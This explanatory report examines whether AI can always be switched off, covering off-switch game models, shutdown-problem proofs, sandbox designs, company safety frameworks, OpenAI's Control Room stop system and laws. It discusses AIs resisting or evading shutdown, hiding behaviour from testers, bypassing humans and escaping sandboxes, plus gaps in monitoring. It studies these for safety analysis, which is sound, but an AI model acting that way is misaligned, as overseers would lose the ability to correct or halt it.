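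The test will need many participants. Suppose someone puts the chance of a dangerous malfunction at 20% and the chance that a safeguard exists and works at 25%. Her residual risk is 15%. If reading about a reliable off switch raises the 25% to 50%, her residual risk falls to 10%. That is a drop of a third, but only five percentage points, and people's estimates about AI vary widely. When Dreksler and colleagues asked for the chance that AI would have subjective experience by 2034, the answers had a standard deviation of over 30 percentage points.

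With that much variation, an experiment would need about 600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference. Dreksler and colleagues had about 250 members of the public for each version of their scenario, and Hou and colleagues had fewer than 200 people for each of their packets. Experiments of that size could easily fail to detect an effect even if belief in safeguards lowers perceived risk as much as it should. Also asking people for their estimates a few weeks beforehand would roughly halve the number needed, if their answers are fairly stable. Asking about the off switch in that earlier survey would show who already assumed there was one.

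## The argument that a misbehaving AI can be switched off

About a third of the experts in Field's survey agreed that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, and there is a reasonable argument for that view. AI developers want to avoid a disaster as much as anyone else, and even a small accident could cost them a lot of money. They own or rent the computers that run their most capable systems, so they can stop a system by shutting down its computers. They should also find most dangerous behaviour in testing, before they release a system. Anything they miss will probably cause minor trouble before it causes a catastrophe, which gives them time to fix it.

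Prominent people have defended most parts of this argument. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, lists objections to worrying about AI, including "We can Always just Turn it Off". Another is that big companies like Google or Microsoft would never release a dangerous product because it might damage their reputation or profits. Yampolskiy also quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks engineers would have to be very talented to build a robot that pursued a goal very effectively, and "extremely stupid and careless" to leave out the obvious safeguards. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a longer survey with the same title, quotes Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, who found it hard to take horror stories about AI seriously because he couldn't see why anybody would install it on a large scale "without a lot of testing".

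Given developers' motives, it is reasonable to expect them to install safeguards, and they can cut the power because they own the computers. But someone still has to notice the problem in time and decide to act, so the argument relies heavily on Minsky's point about testing. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that some faults appear only after release, as with self-driving cars, and that developers may be in a hurry to sell. They also quote the journalist Kelsey Piper, who points out that a smart AI could predict what would make people want to turn it off and avoid doing it while they were watching. If an AI did this, good test results would be weak evidence of safety.

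Yampolskiy answers the off switch objection by arguing that computer viruses are a primitive kind of malicious AI and nobody can just turn them off. The comparison is fair for software that has spread to machines its makers don't control, but it hardly applies to a chatbot that runs only on its developer's own servers, where the objection is strongest.

### Why an AI might avoid shutdown

The standard reply is that an AI pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being stopped. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes the best-known version, Stuart Russell's "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A machine sent to fetch coffee will fail if someone switches it off on the way, so a sufficiently intelligent one has a reason to disable the switch. Russell thinks the same is true of a machine trying to cure cancer or calculate the digits of pi.

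This argument requires the AI to plan ahead, understand that people might stop it, and have some way of preventing them, none of which a spam filter can do. The AI doesn't need to fear death or have a survival instinct.

LeCun answers that evolution gave humans their drive for power and resources, and that engineers have no reason to build it into machines. He knows the coffee argument and thinks any competent engineer would write a safeguard into the robot's objective. He and Russell therefore disagree partly about how hard that safeguard is to write.

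### Obstacles that don't involve resistance

Even a completely passive AI could be hard to switch off in practice, because turning it off may be costly and people may find it difficult to tell whether shutdown is necessary. *The Off Switch*, a set of talk slides by Hadfield-Menell, lists both problems, along with the chance that the system will try to prevent shutdown.

The simplest obstacle to switching off an AI is that its developer can't shut down copies on other people's machines. Detection can also come too late, because shutdown stops further harm but doesn't undo harm already done. If an AI leaked a company's customer medical records a week before an alarm, cutting the power within a minute of the alarm wouldn't reverse the leak.

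People may also be unwilling to use the switch. Conitzer warns that they may be tempted to keep enjoying an AI's benefits instead of telling it to shut down. The levee effect would add to their reluctance as they came to depend on the AI. In a hypothetical example, a company uses an AI to run its warehouses, and the monitoring software raises an alarm. Shutting the AI down would cost $2 million, while leaving it on would do $50 million of harm if the alarm is genuine. Shutdown is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the alarm is genuine is more than 4%.

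But suppose $40 million of the harm would fall on other people. The company would save only $10 million by preventing it, so it has a financial reason to shut the AI down only if the chance is above 20%.

Competition makes it even harder for a company to switch off its AI, since rivals may take its customers while the AI is off. Yampolskiy notes that some developers already see safety work as a burden that would let less careful groups overtake them. These pressures also weaken the argument that companies would never risk their reputation, because a company can also lose business by being too cautious.

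### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used a simple mathematical model to work out when an AI would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. In the model, a robot's only goal is to do what is best for a human, but it isn't certain what that is. When it is considering an action, it can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, or defer to the human by telling her its plan and waiting for her to either allow the action or switch the robot off.

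Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting immediately has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the human always makes the right choice, she will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so deferring to her has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot does best by deferring because the human's decision gives it information it lacks.

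Now suppose that the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*. She allows a good action with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so the value of deferring is:

*0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e*

This is greater than 2 only if *e* is below 0.4, so the robot serves the human better by ignoring her if she is wrong more than 40% of the time.

The robot's own confidence matters just as much. The table repeats the calculation for robots that are more certain that the action is good.

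| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting immediately | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Robot defers only if human error is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | Never strictly better |

With these payoffs, a robot that leans towards acting will defer only if the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. At 99% confidence it gains just 0.1 by deferring to a perfect human, and it will bypass anyone who is wrong more than 1% of the time. A completely certain robot gains nothing even from a perfect human and has a reason to bypass anyone less than perfect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this last result in general. (A robot that thinks the action is probably bad is less of a problem. If it doesn't trust the human's judgment, it switches itself off.)

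A fixed error rate is a simplification, because the human in the original model makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. With one setting of the formula, she chooses wrongly about 45% of the time when the action is worth 1 point either way, but 12% of the time when it is worth 10. The AI is therefore more likely to defer to her in important cases. The model may overestimate people, since a very harmful plan isn't always easy to recognise.

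An AI shouldn't always defer to humans. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a very uncertain robot will have a strong incentive to ask for permission but will be too inefficient to be useful. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies a version in which the human first communicates her preferences to the robot. If she isn't fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants, and even then it might not.

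The result of the off-switch game depends on the robot caring only about what is good for the human. A robot that just wants to deliver coffee gains nothing by waiting for permission, because the human's refusal would only stop the delivery. The game therefore describes an AI that would have a reason to accept shutdown, but it doesn't show that developers are building one.

### When the AI knows something the human doesn't

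Even an AI that shares a human's goals may sometimes bypass a perfectly rational human. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows this with an example about deleting files. A user's computer runs either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. Her AI assistant has some code that works on only one version, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows what running the code is worth to her in each case, and not running it is worth 0.

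| | Code made for 1.0 | Code made for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the AI always asks permission, a user with version 1.0 should refuse, because the average of +3 and −5 is negative. A user with version 2.0 should agree. The average result over the four combinations is then (−1 + 5) ÷ 4, or 1. If the AI instead runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4, or 1.75. The AI and the user can't do better than this, so a perfectly helpful AI will act without the user's approval half the time.

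The AI could fix this by telling the user which code it has. She would then approve only the two good combinations, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if the human knows everything the AI knows, the AI can always defer without making the outcome worse. But an advanced AI might know far more than it could explain. The researchers also found that giving the human somewhat more information, or the AI somewhat less, sometimes makes the AI defer less often.

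### The shutdown problem

LeCun's suggestion of writing a safeguard into the AI's objective raises the shutdown problem of how to design a useful, capable, goal-directed AI that neither resists nor seeks shutdown. Nate Soares, the speaker at the Harvard event, wrote about it with three colleagues in 2015. Thorstad explains in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that they wanted an AI that tolerates or helps with attempts to alter it or turn it off and doesn't deceive or manipulate its programmers. It should also tend to repair its safety measures if they break, and make sure people can still correct it as it changes.

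One might try to keep an AI from resisting shutdown by rewarding it for shutting down. Suppose it expects to score 10 points by finishing its task. If shutdown earns it 8 points, it has a reason to keep people away from its off switch. If shutdown earns it 12, it has a reason to get someone to press the switch, perhaps by frightening them. At exactly 10 it has no reason to do either, but it also has no reason to keep the switch working. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best result that Soares and his colleagues found was an AI that is similarly indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

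The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a more general result in 2024, which Thorstad also describes. Thornley considers an AI that can leave a shutdown button alone or make someone more or less likely to press it. Five of his six assumptions are about how the AI chooses, for example that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. The sixth is that it cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. Under these assumptions, the AI will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen if it keeps running, and will try to get the button pressed if it prefers what it expects from shutdown.

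### Whether these arguments are enough

Thorstad argues that none of this shows it would be hard to shut down an AI that was about to cause a catastrophe. People need an AI to stop when they ask it to and its actions would otherwise lead to disaster, but they don't need it to accept shutdown in every situation.

His objection to the coffee argument is that an AI may have many goals, including respect for what people want, and that some of these goals could outweigh its reason to keep running. A catastrophe would also defeat many goals. For example, an AI that sells coffee needs living customers.

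Thorstad objects to Thornley's argument by comparing the AI to his dog, which would rather eat something it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. Thornley's theorem concerns what an AI prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. A request to stop gives the AI new information, and an AI that cares about people's wishes may also object to tampering with its shutdown button after they have asked it to shut down.

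A request to stop can give an AI enough information to reverse its decision, even if it was almost certain that its plan was good. Suppose an AI is 99.9% sure that its plan is worth +10 and sees a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe worth −1,000. The plan has an expected value of about 9, so the AI would go ahead. Then people who make the wrong call 1% of the time ask it to stop. Given their request, the AI should raise its estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 0.1% to about 9%. The plan's expected value falls to about −81, so the AI should now stop.

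If the bad outcome were worth only −10, the plan would still have an expected value of about +8 after the request, and the AI would carry on. Thorstad's argument is therefore strongest for catastrophes, but it works only if the AI cares about a catastrophe roughly as much as people do. An AI that cared only about coffee would learn from the request that someone was about to switch it off. Thorstad accepts that an AI with little concern for people might resist, but says anyone who expects such an AI has to argue for that separately.

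Thorstad also examines a 2023 proof by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They assume that an AI is equally likely to learn any goal that would have led to the best performance in training. In a situation that training didn't cover, most of those goals may favour carrying on over shutting down, because there are more ways to carry on. Thorstad replies that training also affects behaviour in new situations. A person who has never seen an unattended albino snake still knows not to steal it, and current AI models also apply what they have learned to unfamiliar cases. This is a good objection to the assumption, but it doesn't show that an AI will learn the right lesson about shutdown.

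Some models have interfered with their own shutdown in laboratory tests, but researchers disagree about whether this shows a tendency to resist or just confusion about unclear instructions.

Thorstad thinks exaggerating the problem has drawbacks too. One method of preventing shutdown resistance trains an AI to have no preference between a long run and a short one, so that it has no reason to prolong its own operation. In a simple computer game where pressing a button gives the AI more time to collect coins, an AI trained this way chooses at random between playing on and finishing early, no matter how many coins the longer game offers. It therefore sometimes misses coins it could have collected. That loss might be worth accepting if shutdown resistance is a serious danger, but is wasteful if it isn't.

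### An AI with the goal of shutting down

Conitzer proposes making shutdown the AI's main goal and its useful work a secondary one. Developers would put the AI inside two nested sandboxes, with a shutdown button between them. They would make the outer sandbox as strong as possible and the inner one weak enough that an AI with dangerous abilities could get out. A weak AI couldn't reach the button, so it would do its useful work, while a dangerous one would escape from the inner sandbox and turn itself off.

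The developers could also set up a web page that shuts the AI down as soon as it visits. If the AI gained unrestricted access to the internet, it could immediately achieve its main goal of being shut down and would have no reason to do anything else. This design is attractive because it doesn't depend on people recognising the danger or being willing to give up a profitable system. Conitzer points out that ordinary off switches require both.

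He says he doubts that it would work. The AI might choose a destructive way to shut itself down, or first create other AIs to make sure that it stayed off. It might also fail to pursue the goal its developers intended, because training is imperfect and an AI can behave correctly in every test but differently elsewhere.

Conitzer sketches a proof that the method would prevent anyone from creating a dangerous AI, but it needs four strong assumptions:

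- The developers think of every dangerous ability and make sure that a somewhat weaker AI could already escape from the inner sandbox.
- AI improves gradually enough that they test one of these weaker systems before building a dangerous one.
- The weaker AI goes straight to the button.
- People then stop building stronger systems.

The last assumption may be the hardest to believe, because a company whose expensive new AI keeps switching itself off has an incentive to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again. Conitzer fears an arms race in which developers take bigger and bigger risks, and warns that his proposal should not give people "false confidence".

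### Present systems and more capable ones

Much of the belief in the off switch is correct for a present-day system that runs only on its developer's computers. The developer can stop the program, and cutting the power works whatever the program's goals are. But the belief that people can *always* do this is already false for models that anyone can download. Even where a switch exists, it helps only if someone notices the problem in time and is willing to accept the disruption of a shutdown, and owning the computers guarantees neither.

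Researchers haven't settled whether a more capable AI would have a reason to resist being switched off, or whether it would be able to. The mathematical results don't settle whether it would have a reason, because they all depend on assumptions about the AI. An AI that cares about people and doubts its own judgment has a reason to accept shutdown, while one that is sure of itself or indifferent to people may have a reason to prevent it. Developers can't yet guarantee which kind their training will produce.

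People may be wrong to take comfort from how easily they can switch off today's AI, because the abilities that would make an AI more dangerous would also help it avoid shutdown. These include planning ahead, predicting what people will do and breaking into other computers.

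## Company documents, audits and laws on which safeguards are in place

A developer that owns the computers its AI runs on can always cut the power, but it may not have prepared to do so. Most of the evidence on developers' shutdown preparations and other safeguards comes from the developers themselves.

A safeguard is standard practice if most developers of a class of systems apply it and outsiders can check that they do. The class matters because a protection that every leading chatbot has may be missing from a small firm's new agent. Whether the safeguard is compulsory also matters, since a company can drop a voluntary one when it becomes expensive.

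### Emergency stops on factory machines

The emergency stop on a factory machine easily meets this definition. In the European Union, the Machinery Directive requires manufacturers to fit machinery with at least one emergency stop. The control must be easy to see and quick to reach, and it must stop the dangerous process as fast as possible without creating new risks. The directive exempts hand-held machines and any machine on which an emergency stop wouldn't reduce the risk. A Machinery Regulation with a similar rule will replace the directive in January 2027.

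Most machines can be sold without an outside body inspecting their design. The manufacturer signs a declaration that the machine complies and keeps evidence on file for the authorities, who can order unsafe machines off the market. But a factory owner can see whether a machine has a red emergency stop button and can test it by pressing it.

The directive treats the emergency stop as a back-up to other protections, not a substitute for them. A saw still needs a blade guard, because someone may be injured before anyone can reach the stop button.

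### Anthropic's promises

No law gives a similar list of safeguards that a frontier model must have. The safeguards a developer says it will install are mostly set out in its own safety framework. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was the first company to publish such a framework, in September 2023, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic has since weakened the framework's central promise.

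The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model whose abilities were well short of certain danger thresholds. If a model had passed a threshold, Anthropic had to install a specified set of safeguards and confirm that the model didn't need stronger ones before deploying it.

In February, Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it called a "voluntary framework". This version dropped the pledge to hold back any model that lacked adequate safeguards. In the current version, 3.4, of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company argues that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

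Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its model, or strong evidence that all its close competitors have better safety measures than it does. Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. For example, a model would cross that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

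Anthropic's policy doesn't commit it to wait when it is in a close race with a careless rival. Suppose Anthropic and two other companies are about to build a highly capable model, and one of the others has weak safeguards. Anthropic's promises to wait don't apply, because it isn't clearly ahead and its competitors aren't all careful. Anthropic would also lose the most business by waiting in this situation.

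But a company can do more than it has promised. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, and in late November 2026 it did so. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company stopped the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on future ones. Chief executive Dario Amodei said the training delay was a precaution, not a response to a particular danger. The policy did not require the pause, so Anthropic can end it early without breaking the policy. The company had gone public 11 days before the announcement, and its new shareholders may object to what Amodei called "costly delays".

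Anthropic's promises about present safeguards are firmer. For models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons, it says it will keep or improve its current protections. These include filters, limits on who can use a model without the filters, rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses, and security against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic also plans to log and analyse all important internal AI development work, under a plan it calls "eyes on everything", but only once models cross the threshold for automated research. The policy doesn't mention an off switch.

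GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. It also worries that other developers will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### OpenAI and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. Under the April 2025 edition, a model at the High level needed safeguards before release. If a model reached the Critical level, OpenAI had to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

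Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that in August 2026 OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, came close to the Critical level in cybersecurity, and the company began rewriting the framework. She puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Overhead that large gives a developer a reason to monitor less when a competitor does.

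*Path to Astra*, a post OpenAI published on September 1, named Astra as the company's first model to reach its Critical threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later. Because Astra had reached the threshold, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to its full hacking abilities, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. But OpenAI had set the threshold itself, judged when Astra had reached it, and in the weeks before release was rewriting the rules for what should happen when a model does.

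The company has since described tighter controls. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that a model must pass one safety review before moving from research to use by employees, and another before public release. OpenAI now thinks developers should train frontier models without live internet access. It has its strongest models try to break out of their sandboxes, and it monitors all internal use in which a model has access to tools. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, Astra's successor, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

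Another OpenAI document, the Model Spec, sets out how the company's models should behave. OpenAI updated it in October and, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, admitted that current models don't yet fully reflect the new text. Someone who read the Model Spec as a description of how ChatGPT behaves now would trust ChatGPT too much.

In aviation and nuclear power, a safety case is a full, structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. OpenAI's September paper, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It described full safety cases as an aspiration. By November, OpenAI required an approved "safety case" for every research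 job in which a model acts as an agent. The company may have made fast progress in those six weeks, but more likely, these cases are less rigorous than the term implies in aviation.

### A stop function for research

OpenAI also has something close to the off switch that people imagine. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes Control Room, a system that the company announced in November for halting jobs on its research computers. It works like this:

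1. A researcher starts a job, such as a test of a new model, and the job's code gets an ID number from Control Room.
2. Each time the job needs output from the model, it sends the ID to the software that runs the model.
3. That software checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If a monitoring system decides that the job should stop, it sends the ID to Control Room, which refuses all further requests from that job.

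If Control Room breaks down, every request fails and all the jobs stop. Engineers design emergency stops the same way, so that a cut wire halts the machine instead of disabling the button. OpenAI put the check in the software that runs the models because researchers constantly rewrite the code for individual jobs and could easily leave out a safeguard.

According to OpenAI, a model can keep producing output for at most 35 seconds after the instruction to stop. The delay comes from a cache that stores recent answers from Control Room so that Control Room doesn't have to handle every request. The 35 seconds don't include the time needed to notice the problem. Refusing further output also wouldn't necessarily stop a program that the agent had already started on another computer.

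Control Room covers research, and OpenAI says it already had ways to take down the models it serves to customers. Other developers that run models on computers they control should be able to do the same, whether or not their frameworks mention it. In June, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 on national security grounds, within days of its release. Such an order is useful only if the developer can withdraw the model.

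Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have published a test of Control Room, and ChatGPT users have no way to check the 35-second figure.

### Who checks the companies

GovAI points out that Anthropic's new safety reports still rely largely on self-reporting. For example, in February Anthropic set a goal of building a better way to find jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. The new method had to match or beat the combined efforts of the hundreds of outsiders in its "bug bounty", which pays people to find weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met this goal on October 6, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run on its biological weapons filters. Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself, though its claim may well be true.

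Anthropic's policy provides for two kinds of outside check. About once a year, a third party reviews whether the company has followed its own procedures, rather than whether the safeguards work. The other check is a full external review of a risk report, which Anthropic produces every three to six months to assess the dangers of its models. This review is required only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. Anthropic's board, its Long-Term Benefit Trust (which appoints some of the directors) or its leaders decide whether a report meets those conditions. The trust can also request a review at any other time.

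Closer inspection has begun. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic is working with "embedded evaluators", outsiders who get access similar to an employee's. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes OpenAI's version:

- Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them.
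- METR, which tests the abilities of frontier models, will carry out separate assessments of alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the tests of alignment that OpenAI runs after training.
- Goodfire will analyse models while they are still in training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Outside inspections could provide the evidence that company documents can't, because the inspectors will see source code, monitoring systems and records of when staff intervened. Almost all the experts in the 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues said companies should do this. But OpenAI announced its inspection agreements only in November, the main findings are still to come, and OpenAI chose the inspectors itself.

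### Counting safeguards across the industry

Anthropic and OpenAI publish more about their safeguards than most developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. This count shows that frameworks are common among the best-known developers, but not what share of all developers has one.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies. The institute collected evidence on 37 indicators up to June 3, 2026, from public documents and a questionnaire that five of the nine answered. Seven AI researchers and governance experts then graded each company from A to F in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades.

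| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | F | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | F | D− | F |
| xAI | F | D− | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

*"Existential safety" covers a company's strategy, research and internal controls for preventing catastrophe from very advanced AI.*

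A narrow majority of the nine companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) have published and updated safety frameworks. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek have published none, and the reviewers told Mistral to publish a full one.

It is less clear that companies would act on their frameworks. The reviewers found no procedure at xAI that ties crossing a danger threshold to a release decision. They couldn't tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the agreement of top executives. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group. The reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or cancelled earlier pledges to pause on their own if danger thresholds came near.

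The grades are opinions. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI risk, the reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators, and at least two of them, Stuart Russell and David Krueger, are known for warning about extinction. A different panel might have been more generous. A company that discloses little also tends to get a low grade, even if its safeguards are good. The findings about who has published what are more reliable, since anyone can look them up, but the evidence predates the Hugging Face attack and the changes that followed.

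Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their models. The average was 41, down from 58 a year earlier. Some of the drop must come from a harder test, because the researchers added new indicators and made several old ones stricter. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies submitted their own reports and the researchers compiled the other six, including Anthropic's. The index measures openness, not safety, so a company with weak safeguards could score well by disclosing them. It covers models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4, which are now several generations old.

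### Agents built on other companies' models

When a firm builds an agent on another company's model, the agent inherits some of the model's safeguards. If the model refuses to write a computer virus, the agent usually will too. But the firm decides which files the agent can open, whether it can spend money, and when it has to ask permission. The model's developer can't test those choices in advance for every product someone might build.

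The *2025 AI Agent Index* documents 30 leading agents, using public information and correspondence with developers. According to the AI Agent Index website, the developers of 25 agents disclose no results from their own safety tests, and 23 agents have no third-party testing. Only four agents have their own system card, a document in which a developer reports a system's abilities, test results and safeguards.

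The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* lists ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use as the four agents with their own system cards. All four come from companies that also develop the underlying models. No agent in the index that runs on another company's model has its own system card.

A company's silence about a safeguard is only weak evidence that the safeguard is missing, since a small firm may have tested its agent carefully and never written up the results. But the researchers gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, which was an easy opportunity to mention good results. AI Agent Index reports that only 23% had responded by publication, with substantive comments on just 4 of the 30 agents. In any case, a safeguard that nobody outside the company can check doesn't count as standard practice, even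 if many firms have it.

### Models that anyone can download

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor or shut down the copies that others run, and most of its other safeguards become optional. A user can train the model further on examples of obedient answers until it stops refusing requests, and can run it without any filters.

Testing before release is the main exception, because it happens before anyone has a copy of the model. A developer that finds a dangerous ability can decide not to publish the weights. Yet DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and Z.ai, which have all published the weights of major models, each got an F for risk assessment in the Future of Life Institute's index. The developers whose later safeguards are easiest to remove therefore seem to test the least, or at least to disclose the least about their testing.

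### What the law requires

The EU AI Act has a rule much like the one for factory machines. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. This is the clearest legal requirement for an AI off switch, but it is not yet in force. It was due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it to December 2, 2027 for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and medical devices.

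"High-risk" refers to how people use a system, not how capable it is. Software that sorts job applications will need a stop button, but a frontier model that answers general questions will need one only if someone puts it to a high-risk use. Even for high-risk systems, the Act requires a stop button only where it is "appropriate and proportionate".

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties. Since August 2025, they have had to test these models, including by simulating attacks, and to assess and reduce risks that could affect the EU as a whole. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act doesn't require these developers to build a stop function, but the Commission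 can order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which asks them to use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. Signatories send their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office but don't always have to publish them in full, so the regulator may know about safeguards that the public can't see. This may partly explain why Mistral, a French company that signed the code, did so badly in an index that relies heavily on public documents.

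In the United States, the main rules come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law doesn't require a framework to include specific safeguards. For example, a company has to describe how it uses outside assessors, but it doesn't have to hire any.

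SB 53 makes a company's promises binding, but the company can change them if it publishes the new version and its reasons. Anthropic says it handles laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks, so California may enforce one of those less well-known documents rather than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy.

Penalties are small for the companies these laws cover. According to Lawfare, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers with annual revenue of $500 million or more. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. A court case may be a stronger deterrent. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

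New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It resembles California's but gives developers only 72 hours to report a serious incident. Illinois lawmakers have taken up the subject in SB 315.

AI developers are asking for stricter federal rules. In June Amodei argued that President Trump's executive order on AI should make testing mandatory for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). By November he was proposing legislation that would also require audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI could improve itself. Axios notes that critics suspect Anthropic wants strict rules to lock in its own lead.

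### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. They promised to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. Scripps News describes the accord as a commitment to "self-police". It has no legal force, so a company that broke its promises would not be fined under it, though it might suffer embarrassment or anger the president.

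The accord has still had some effect. OpenAI cites it as one reason for giving its four evaluators access, and announced them within about two months of signing. The EU's stop-button rule was then more than a year from taking effect. A voluntary agreement can work faster than a law, particularly when companies are already under pressure, but it lasts only as long as the pressure does. The accord also doesn't cover companies that didn't sign, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Mistral.

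### How standard each safeguard is

Among AI safeguards, refusal training comes closest to being as common and easy to test as a factory stop button. Most leading chatbots have it, and anyone can test it by typing a harmful request. A stop function is probably just as common among models that run on their developers' own computers, but outsiders mostly can't check that it exists or works.

| Safeguard | How common is it? | Does the law require it? | Can outsiders check it? |
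|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Usual in leading chatbots. Users can remove it from downloaded models. | Not by name. The EU requires developers of the most capable models to reduce serious risks by some means. | Yes. Anyone can try harmful requests, and researchers run standard tests. |
| Filters | Anthropic promises to keep them for chemical and biological weapons. Optional for anyone running a downloaded model. | Not by name, as above. | Partly. Bug bounties let outsiders attack some of them. |
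| Monitoring | OpenAI reports it for most uses of its frontier models. Developers can't monitor downloaded copies. | Only indirectly, through duties to report serious incidents. | Barely so far. METR and Apollo Research are to examine OpenAI's. |
| Pre-release testing | Usual at the leading companies. The makers of 25 of 30 agents disclose no safety results. | Yes, in the EU, for the most capable models. | Partly. Some developers use outside testers, but 23 of 30 agents have had none. |
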